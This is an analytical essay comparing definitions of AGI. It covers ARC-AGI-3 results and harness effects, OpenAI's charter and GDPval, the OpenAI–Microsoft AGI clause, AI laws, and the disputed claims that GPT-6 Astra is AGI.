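The launch scores may have understated how well the models could learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games, replacing the grids with short strings of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official games, then needed an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were 24 and 23. The copies are inexact because some of the original rules are spatial, but the result suggests that part of the early gap came from difficulty reading grids. The foundation concludes that perception was no obstacle, citing a game on which Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University. That shows the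 model could read that game once people had supplied a strategy, but the grids may still have made it harder for the model to find one itself.

The later scores may instead overstate how well the models learn new tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

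### Two harnesses and two scores

At launch, the foundation said that official scores would not involve a harness, since an AGI shouldn't need help designed for a particular task. The Duke harness had worked very well on one game, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with it on another. Still, some software has to send the grids to the model, return its moves, and handle its earlier thoughts.

OpenAI found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not its plans. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. A person in the same position would have to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI turned on two general settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises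 an overlong conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output was about a sixth as long.

Some reports compare the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.16%, but the first figure comes from the public games and the second from private ones. It isn't clear which are easier, because the foundation's April paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

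ARC Prize therefore tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra preserve its hidden reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

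The harness affected Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol, the older model, had used the Standard harness, so the like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

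The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The 99.9% figure, which Astra reached with added memory, is probably the fairer measure of how it would learn in ordinary use, because learning depends on memory and the human players kept theirs from one move to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues might call the added memory a contortion, whereas Burnell and colleagues would count it as part of the system. Astra learned the games with frozen weights, so a definition that requires learning to change the weights would not count this result as learning.

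At its highest reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines could solve the games. However, the measure doesn't count the model's thinking between moves, and people were still far more efficient by cost. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the private test set, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

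ARC Prize writes of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", although its president, Greg Kamradt, spoke of "human parity on the benchmark" in OpenAI's launch announcement. The two statements are consistent because the foundation's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, while the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, which much human work lacks. Failing the games would have been good evidence against calling Astra AGI, but passing them leaves most human skills untested. The foundation has not said how many other kinds of task a system would have to master to meet the definition. It calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI a moving target and plans further benchmarks, so a developer could keep calling its system "not AGI" as long as there was another test to try.

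### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, agree with Chollet about learning but want to drop the word "general". In February 2026, they proposed "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the field's goal. A system has it if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills.

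Goldfeder and colleagues begin their case against AGI by claiming that people aren't general either. They argue that evolution fitted humans to a limited set of tasks, and that people don't notice what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant at chess only because other humans are worse, since a modern computer can easily beat him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but few people who call humans general mean that humans can solve every possible problem.

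They also say that true generality is impossible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, it states that all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. A small prediction problem shows why. A program sees three digits, each 0 or 1, and has to guess the fourth. Any three digits, even 000, can be followed by either 0 or 1, so whatever rule the program follows, it will be right for exactly eight of the sixteen possible sequences.

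This holds only if the sixteen sequences are equally common. If the digits record whether a shop is open each hour, 0000 and 1111 will come up much more often than 0101. Suppose those two make up half of all cases and the other fourteen sequences share the rest equally. A program that always repeats the last digit is then right 71% of the time, and one that always picks the opposite is right 29% of the time. The real world has a lot of this kind of structure. Objects stay where someone put them, and prices and grammar have patterns. A learner that expects regularities can therefore do well on a very wide range of real tasks without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also doesn't rule out Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments more weight than complex ones, as the example with the buttons shows.

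Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of resources, arguing that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is a different argument, and it assumes that each task needs its own share. Someone who learns arithmetic doesn't have to learn it again for invoices, recipes and bus timetables. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can also hurt when the tasks compete for capacity.

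The remaining claim is that, in practice, a specialist will usually beat a generalist with the same resources. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, supports this. But Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system might match a specialist if it had specialised parts inside, and a customer would have no reason to care how such a system was divided up. Their own goal is also very broad, since it covers every task humans can do. They don't define "useful", and "speed" needs a unit. Astra is faster than people when speed is measured in actions, but much less efficient when it is measured in dollars.

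If developers followed this preference for specialists, some of the most powerful systems would be narrow by design. A program that could only find and exploit flaws in banking software, but did so better than any human, would fail to meet nearly every definition of AGI. Its maker could truthfully call it "not AGI" even though it could be dangerous.

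## Definitions by economic output, and what contracts and laws attach to them

AGI can also be defined by paid work. This seems to avoid the argument over which abilities belong on the list, since employers have already shown what they will pay for. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. For several years, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft also depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. To apply the charter's definition to the office assistant, one has to decide what nearly every word in it means.

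### The charter's terms

OpenAI's charter doesn't specify how autonomous a "highly autonomous" system must be. It sets no minimum time that a system must work alone and no limit on how often a person may step in, so a developer can easily keep a system outside the definition. For example, an assistant that plans a week of deliveries from one instruction is arguably no longer highly autonomous if the developer makes it wait for a manager's approval before every action. It can still plan deliveries as well as before, and a customer may later remove the approval step.

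"Outperform humans" leaves open which humans, so the assistant could again pass when compared with adults in general and fail against lawyers. The charter also doesn't specify whether performance means quality alone or includes price and speed. Suppose a lawyer's contract is slightly better than the assistant's but costs 900 euros and takes two days, while the assistant's costs two euros and takes four minutes. Many customers would choose the assistant, although someone judging only the documents would choose the lawyer.

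"Most" could refer to workers, wages or tasks. In a hypothetical economy of 100 people, 60 do physical work for $30,000 a year and 40 do office work for $80,000. A system that outperforms all the office workers but can't do any physical work outperforms only 40% of the workers. But office workers earn $3.2 million of the $5 million total, so by wages the system outperforms humans at 64% of the work.

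Now suppose that each office job consists of twenty equally long tasks, and the system is better than people at only nineteen of them. It covers 61% of all wages if we count by task, but none if we count by job, because every job still needs a person for the twentieth task. The job count can understate the effect on workers, since an employer with 40 office workers might give the leftover tasks to two of them and dismiss the other 38.

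The phrase "economically valuable work" presumably includes nursing, building and cleaning, since OpenAI did not limit it to office work. The work that counts as valuable also changes over time. If a system translates documents for almost nothing, customers stop paying much for translation, and it becomes a smaller share of the economy. The valuable work that remains is increasingly work the system does badly. On this reading, a system could keep improving for years without ever outperforming people at "most" of it. Fixing the list of work at a particular date would solve the problem, but OpenAI doesn't specify a date.

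OpenAI has also used looser wording. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In a court filing against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) called it artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", which, taken literally, includes a chess computer. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the public definition as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. That version omits autonomy and physical work, and it requires a system only to match humans, not outperform them. These are probably just summaries for different readers, but a system could meet one of them and fail the charter's definition.

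### GDPval

The nearest thing to a test of the charter's definition also came from OpenAI. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared the work of AI models with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. From each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. GPT-4o labeled each task in a Labor Department database as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight given to important and frequent tasks. People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

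Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and asks for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete one, and a few take weeks. For the published results, Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. Other experts in the same occupation compared the model's product with the human one without being told which was which, and each comparison took them over an hour. (They may sometimes have guessed. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.)

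Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, produced work that graders rated as good as or better than the human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The result dates from autumn 2025, and OpenAI's own models had been improving roughly linearly, so later models probably score well above that. But even a score above 50% wouldn't prove that a model outperforms professionals, because the figure includes ties. A model that won 30 comparisons out of 100, tied 20 and lost 50 would score 50% despite losing more often than it won. Human graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a small lead over the professionals would be weak evidence that a model is better.

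Some of the models' failures were easy to fix. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 generated had stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its work and look at the pages as images. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. A developer who cited the original score as proof that GPT-5 fell short of AGI would have relied partly on a weakness that customers could reduce with a similar prompt.

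A very high score would not settle the charter's question. Patwardhan and colleagues started from wage data for 831 occupations and kept 44 that suited computers. They also left out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, personal information, a firm's own software or talking to other people. An office worker may spend much of the day on such tasks. For example, the delivery planner in the company's office might know that one driver's estimates are always an hour too optimistic, although nobody has written it down.

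The tasks also come with all the background the model needs, and the model gets one attempt. At work, people often have to find out what the client wants, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that models did worse when they received less context. GDPval therefore provides little evidence about whether a system is "highly autonomous". The estimated savings have the same limitation because, in the main scenario, an expert reads the model's output, asks for another attempt if it isn't good enough, and does the task personally if the model keeps failing. So a model can save a firm a lot of money while an expert supervises everything it produces.

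Separate tasks are also easier than a job in which each step depends on the last. If a system gets each step right 90% of the time, and errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it will finish a ten-step job correctly only about 35% of the time. A system that can notice and repair its own mistakes might do much better, but a test of isolated tasks doesn't measure that ability. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* criticizes OpenAI for leaving GDPval out of its September 2026 launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter concedes that a high score would not have proved that Astra was AGI, and that the missing score doesn't disprove it.

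### The Microsoft agreement

A vague definition of AGI causes more trouble in a contract than in a mission statement. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end.

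The 2019 contract later became public as an exhibit in the trial between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement used the charter's definition in the singular, "a highly autonomous system". Read strictly, the charter's plural might cover a set of specialised products that together outperform people, while the contract required one system that could do so alone. Probably nobody intended the difference, but lawyers could still argue over it. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

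In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a very different test, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. It said that under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Neither company had published the agreement. Willison, a software developer, quotes the report and asks whether AGI had simply become whatever could earn that much. According to The Decoder, the reported test also required systems to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

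The two accounts would give different results. If profit were the whole test, a highly profitable advertising system with fairly narrow abilities could count as AGI, but it would fail a test that had both parts. Under either account, a system that could do every job in the economy might not count if rival companies had equally good ones and competition kept prices low. The profit condition is a poor measure of what a system can do, but it makes sense as protection for investors, who would receive their full return before OpenAI could take the technology away.

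The companies changed the procedure on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business. In its announcement, Microsoft (2025) stated that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several things still depended on AGI:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
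- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would remain the exclusive home of OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, however, would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", the announcement's only reference to safety. TechRadar noted that the announcement said only that a panel would verify the declaration. The companies did not name the panel's members or explain who would choose them or what test they would apply. Under these terms, OpenAI had a financial reason to want an early verdict, and Microsoft had one to want a late verdict.

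Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had expressed similar doubts. The Decoder contrasts their doubts with the money that depended on the term. On 27 February 2026, after OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026).

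Two months later, on 27 April 2026, the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel.

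Commentators interpreted the gap slightly differently. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was gone "as far as I can tell", while The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported this without qualification. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) went further, reporting that the panel no longer existed and that OpenAI had no formal duty to announce AGI.

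The announcement best supports Willison's cautious version. It clearly removes the link between AGI and revenue sharing, but it does not mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, which under the October terms could end when the panel verified AGI. Those rights might have kept the definition and the panel in effect. The strongest evidence that they didn't is a September 2026 remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" (quoted by Tech Trenches from Axios). IPO filings might normally show such terms, but OpenAI's June filing was reported to be confidential (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*).

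The charter's definition of AGI was still on OpenAI's website in summer 2026, after the clause had ended, but it no longer appears to determine who pays whom. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. They still mention working with "other AGI efforts", but heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found them less concerned with a future AGI and more with present political questions.

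### What triggers legal duties

The leading laws on advanced AI base a developer's duties on the computing power used to train the model, the developer's revenue, and what the model can do, not on whether the system is AGI. Computing power here means the total number of arithmetic operations in training, so a threshold might be set at 10^26 operations.

| Law | Models covered | Trigger for the strictest duties |
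|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models with "significant generality" that can competently do a wide range of tasks | Abilities on a par with the most advanced models, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
| California's SB 53 | Broadly trained, adaptable models that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, from 2027 | As in California | As in California |

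If the office assistant's maker trained its own model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the EU would require it to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks it found and report serious incidents. The model would fall below the threshold in California's law. If the next version took ten times as much computing power, California's law would apply as well, and the maker would have to publish a report on the model when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the maker also earned over $500 million a year, it would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Calling the assistant "not AGI" would change none of these duties. If the maker had instead bought access to another company's model and written only the scaffold, most of them would fall on the other company.

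The EU law allows an appeal that resembles a not-AGI claim. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. But the developer needs evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also impose the stricter duties on a model below the threshold. Its criteria include how autonomous the model is, how well it adapts to new tasks and which tools it can use. Some features that developers cite in not-AGI claims could therefore matter, but only as facts about the model that the Commission can examine alongside its other abilities.

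California's definition of catastrophic risk treats autonomy in a similar way. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could result from a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that could not act alone would pose less of that risk. It could also result from expert-level help with making a biological or chemical weapon. A system that only answers questions could give that help, so its developer would still have to consider that risk.

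Calling a system "narrow" could matter more than calling it "not AGI", if the description is true. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply only to models that are general, and California's law covers only models that developers train on broad data and design for a wide range of uses. A program that only finds and exploits flaws in banking software might therefore fall outside both sets of rules, even if training it took enormous computing power. Other laws would still apply, including criminal laws against breaking into computers. The EU Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, which cover both narrow and general programs.

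The term AGI appears in American federal law. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose subjects include AGI. The provision imposes no safety duties on private developers, so a company gains no exemption by denying that its product is AGI.

Denying that a system is AGI could create a legal problem. SB 53 forbids developers of covered models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, except for good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A company that wrote only "our assistant is not AGI" would probably not break this rule, because it could point to many definitions of AGI. But its choice of definition would not be a defence if it added that the assistant therefore could not help anyone attack a power grid, when its own tests showed that it could.

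## One system, several verdicts

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within a week, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive had both said that AGI was here, without specifying a definition. The researchers who disagreed had access to the same published results.

### The claims and the replies

At the launch briefing, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he answered, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*. He was less definite in an interview recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous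 model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold (卜, *OpenAI总裁*).

Talk of an "era" is hard to refute. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, treats it as a historical claim and points out that the first smartphone began the smartphone era without every feature of today's phones. Astra could likewise fail many tests and still mark the start of an era. "We're there" is a claim about the present, which no one can check without a definition.

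Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, by contrast, posted that "AGI has arrived". According to the Free Press Journal, the same post credited Nvidia's hardware, with more than 100,000 of its systems used to train Astra.

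Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches people at everything, but not the claim that it matches them at most things. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe Astra is AGI, on the grounds that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. That seems a better reason to withhold judgment than to conclude that Astra isn't AGI.

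Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, answered Huang with a test he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The test has ten very different tasks, and success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes it among many proposed tests, going back to Turing's, and notes that none has general acceptance among researchers.

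People who had used the term long before OpenAI did were also divided. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Ben Goertzel says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Under Gubrud's definition, though, a machine that does a researcher's work in less time would seem to qualify as AGI. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how inefficiently such systems learn, because he thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues instead that AGI came with the first large language models, because predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that the tasks people can give such a model become open-ended.

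By December the argument had moved to newer models, though no one had settled it for Astra. Inc. Russia reported in late November that Shane Legg, who gave AGI its name, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, which suggests he did not think it had already arrived. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick judged a new Anthropic model to be "almost" AGI. OpenAI had by then released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that it could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what the user wanted. That model would score very highly under a definition that counts solved problems, but someone hiring an office worker might not rate it so highly.

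### Astra under each definition

The evidence on Astra is extensive but uneven. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of business workflows that span several applications. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and ranked it well below Sol on its own version of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work.

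Some of OpenAI's figures also changed. A draft for journalists gave 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the public page gave 99.9%. After the launch, OpenAI changed the published rate of invented facts from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two doctoral researchers at Stanford, suspected that the company had rerun tests with small changes to find the best score. None of these revisions is large enough to alter a row in the following table.

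| Definition | What it measures | Evidence available on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Open-ended ability that comes with mastery of language | It takes on law, mathematics, software and office work from ordinary instructions | AGI, but so were much earlier models |
| Chen and colleagues, in *Nature* | Ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do | They had already judged earlier models to be general | AGI, but so were earlier models |
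| Goertzel and Pennachin | Broad problem-solving with some self-understanding and self-control | Goertzel's own use of it; no agreed test of self-understanding | Cannot be decided by testing; Goertzel says it falls short |
| DeepMind's levels | Percentile among skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | No published grade | Cannot be decided whether it is above "Emerging" |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Percentile in each faculty among adults with a secondary education | No published profile | Cannot be decided; no profile is named as AGI |
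| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten abilities | No published score | Cannot be decided |
| Legg and Hutter | Expected reward across all computable environments | Nobody can calculate it exactly | Cannot be decided; no pass mark |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Very strong results on one family of games | Cannot be decided; ARC Prize doesn't claim it |
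| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and better work than humans in most of the economy | No GDPval score at launch; 41.4% on AutomationBench | Cannot be decided; nothing published shows that it qualifies |

The two definitions that Astra clearly meets don't support Huang, because earlier models also met them. Anyone who adopts one of them should say that AGI arrived some time ago and that a better version came out in September. To argue that AGI arrived with Astra, Huang would need a definition that Astra meets and earlier models don't, and he didn't offer one.

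"Cannot be decided" covers three situations. A team with access to Astra could grade it on Hendrycks's ten abilities fairly soon, but nobody has published a result. Astra might well fall short, since GPT-5 scored zero for retaining new information and Hendrycks doesn't give credit for notes kept by a scaffold. Legg and Hutter's formula has no pass mark, so no amount of testing would produce a verdict. A verdict under the charter requires both more evidence and a decision about what "most" and "highly autonomous" mean.

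Evidence about autonomy arrived in November, but it concerns OpenAI's agents in general, not Astra alone. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the agents now complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The charter sets no minimum for "highly autonomous", so someone could fairly cite these figures for or against applying the term.

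AGI Society also raises the question of which system is being assessed. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. If the proof holds up, it is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it shouldn't count as something Astra did.

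### Why more evidence may not end the dispute

The philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term "essentially contested concepts" for concepts that competent people keep disagreeing about how to apply, even when none of them is confused. "Democracy" is a familiar example. Two people can agree about every fact of a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still dispute whether it is democratic, because one gives most weight to majority rule and the other to protection for minorities. The word also expresses approval, so neither side wants to give it up.

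AGI resembles this in some ways. It is complex, since memory, learning, autonomy and breadth could all arguably be part of it, and calling a system AGI usually implies that it is important. But Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a common exemplar, an original case they all try to live up to. Human intelligence is the obvious candidate, yet Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't mention people. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions and concludes only that better evidence about systems can't be relied on to end the argument.

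Some of the dispute over whether a system is AGI would probably disappear if people named the definition they were using, such as "charter-AGI" or "Hendrycks-AGI". The rest would be about which definition deserves the plain name, so "AGI" is not merely ambiguous in the way "bank" is. Which definition gets the name matters to a company whose stated mission is to build AGI.

Aguilera Briones's paper, from June 2026, proposes a procedure called DAF-AGI for comparing definitions as public standards. It rates each one low, partial or high on five questions:

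- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test;
- whether the definition requires breadth;
- whether it states what role autonomy plays;
- whether it specifies the standard or the people for comparison;
- whether its meaning stays the same over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones refuses to combine these into one score. For Brockman's remark, the audit would record little more than that an interested party judged its own product by a criterion it hadn't stated. That doesn't make the remark false, and Aguilera Briones makes the same point about interests in general.

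None of the definitions rated high on all five questions. The psychometric definition of Hendrycks and colleagues and Chollet's learning-based one did best, each rating high on three. Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to a typical claim from 2023 to 2025, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The systems qualified only under a definition based on task performance, and only if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. Under the economic definition, the question couldn't be settled without evidence that machines were replacing labour. The systems were "Emerging" on DeepMind's levels, and the claim wasn't enough to qualify them under the psychometric or learning-based definitions.

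Aguilera Briones alone selected the definitions, composed the claim and did the scoring for this demonstration. Nobody else has validated the procedure or checked whether other raters would agree. Aguilera Briones acknowledges these limits. Another weakness is that the performance-based definition, which rated lowest of the five, is a composite that Aguilera Briones constructed, not one that a particular author defends. Chen and colleagues' version requires breadth across domains and might have rated better.

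The results are also dated. The learning-based "no" relied on a 2025 competition whose best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 5 has since scored above 90% on that test. New evidence therefore does change verdicts within a definition, sometimes in a year, but it doesn't settle which definition to use.

### Whether to keep the word

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should pursue several specific goals instead of AGI. They say the shared term creates an illusion of consensus. The September claims are a fair example, since Brockman and Huang appeared to agree but neither said what they were agreeing on. The paper also describes a "generality debt", which developers build up when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions. For example, a company that sells its office assistant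 as good at everything can avoid deciding what the assistant is for and who should check the contracts it drafts.

This is persuasive as advice on choosing research projects, but weaker as a remedy for public confusion, because researchers can't make companies give up the word, and companies that do may pick a worse one. In November Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, announced that "superintelligence is arriving", and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that nobody has agreed on a technical threshold for that either. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field needs one unifying goal, it could be "supporting and benefiting human beings", but people would dispute that goal at least as much as they dispute AGI.

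In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument. No threshold of general capability will bring sudden effects, they say, because firms and institutions take years to adopt a technology and reorganise around it, so policymakers have no reason to wait for an announcement or to panic when one comes. Events since September fit this fairly well. Brockman's remark triggered no legal duty, but OpenAI's rating of Astra's cyber abilities, which doesn't depend on the definition of AGI, affected how the company released Astra.

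But slow adoption protects people only from effects that need adoption. One skilled attacker with a new tool can do damage long before most firms have changed how they work. So other milestones could still matter even if AGI is not one. OpenAI now proposes capability thresholds that don't use the term "AGI". In an essay described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), it suggests basing them mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. A model that gave each actual next word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor would have a lower perplexity. Perplexity is far easier to measure than AGI, but we can't tell from it whether a model can break into a bank's computers.

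The remaining option is to keep the word and define it every time. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) shows the benefit by comparing two forecasts. In October, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so it is unclear how he will mark the prediction next year. LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters, counts a system as AGI if it beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median date was 2050. Because LEAP defined the term, people will be able to tell whether the forecast was right, even if they dislike the definition.

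Precise definitions have drawbacks. Mollick counts a system as AGI if it can match the majority of experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers, and he acknowledges that this leaves out most actual jobs. Majumdar proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can reverse a verdict. Suppose AGI means completing at least 95% of tasks, and a system can do everything except tasks that depend on yesterday's conversation. The system is AGI if those make up 5% of the tasks, but not if they make up 5.1%. Any exam with a pass mark has this feature, so it is a reason to publish the score with the verdict rather than to give up on definitions. Majumdar also shows that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI, although testers can still collect good evidence about a particular one.

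Leaving the meaning of "AGI" rough has some merit. Bauschard, who writes about education, calls Astra only "proto-AGI" but thinks schools should prepare anyway, because a system can undermine the assumptions behind schooling without meeting every philosopher's definition of AGI. Similarly, people can sensibly save for middle age even though it has no exact starting date. Aguilera Briones also allows for a rough meaning. A word that helps people coordinate can be vaguer than one that has to settle a dispute, and a warning should come early even if that means some false alarms.

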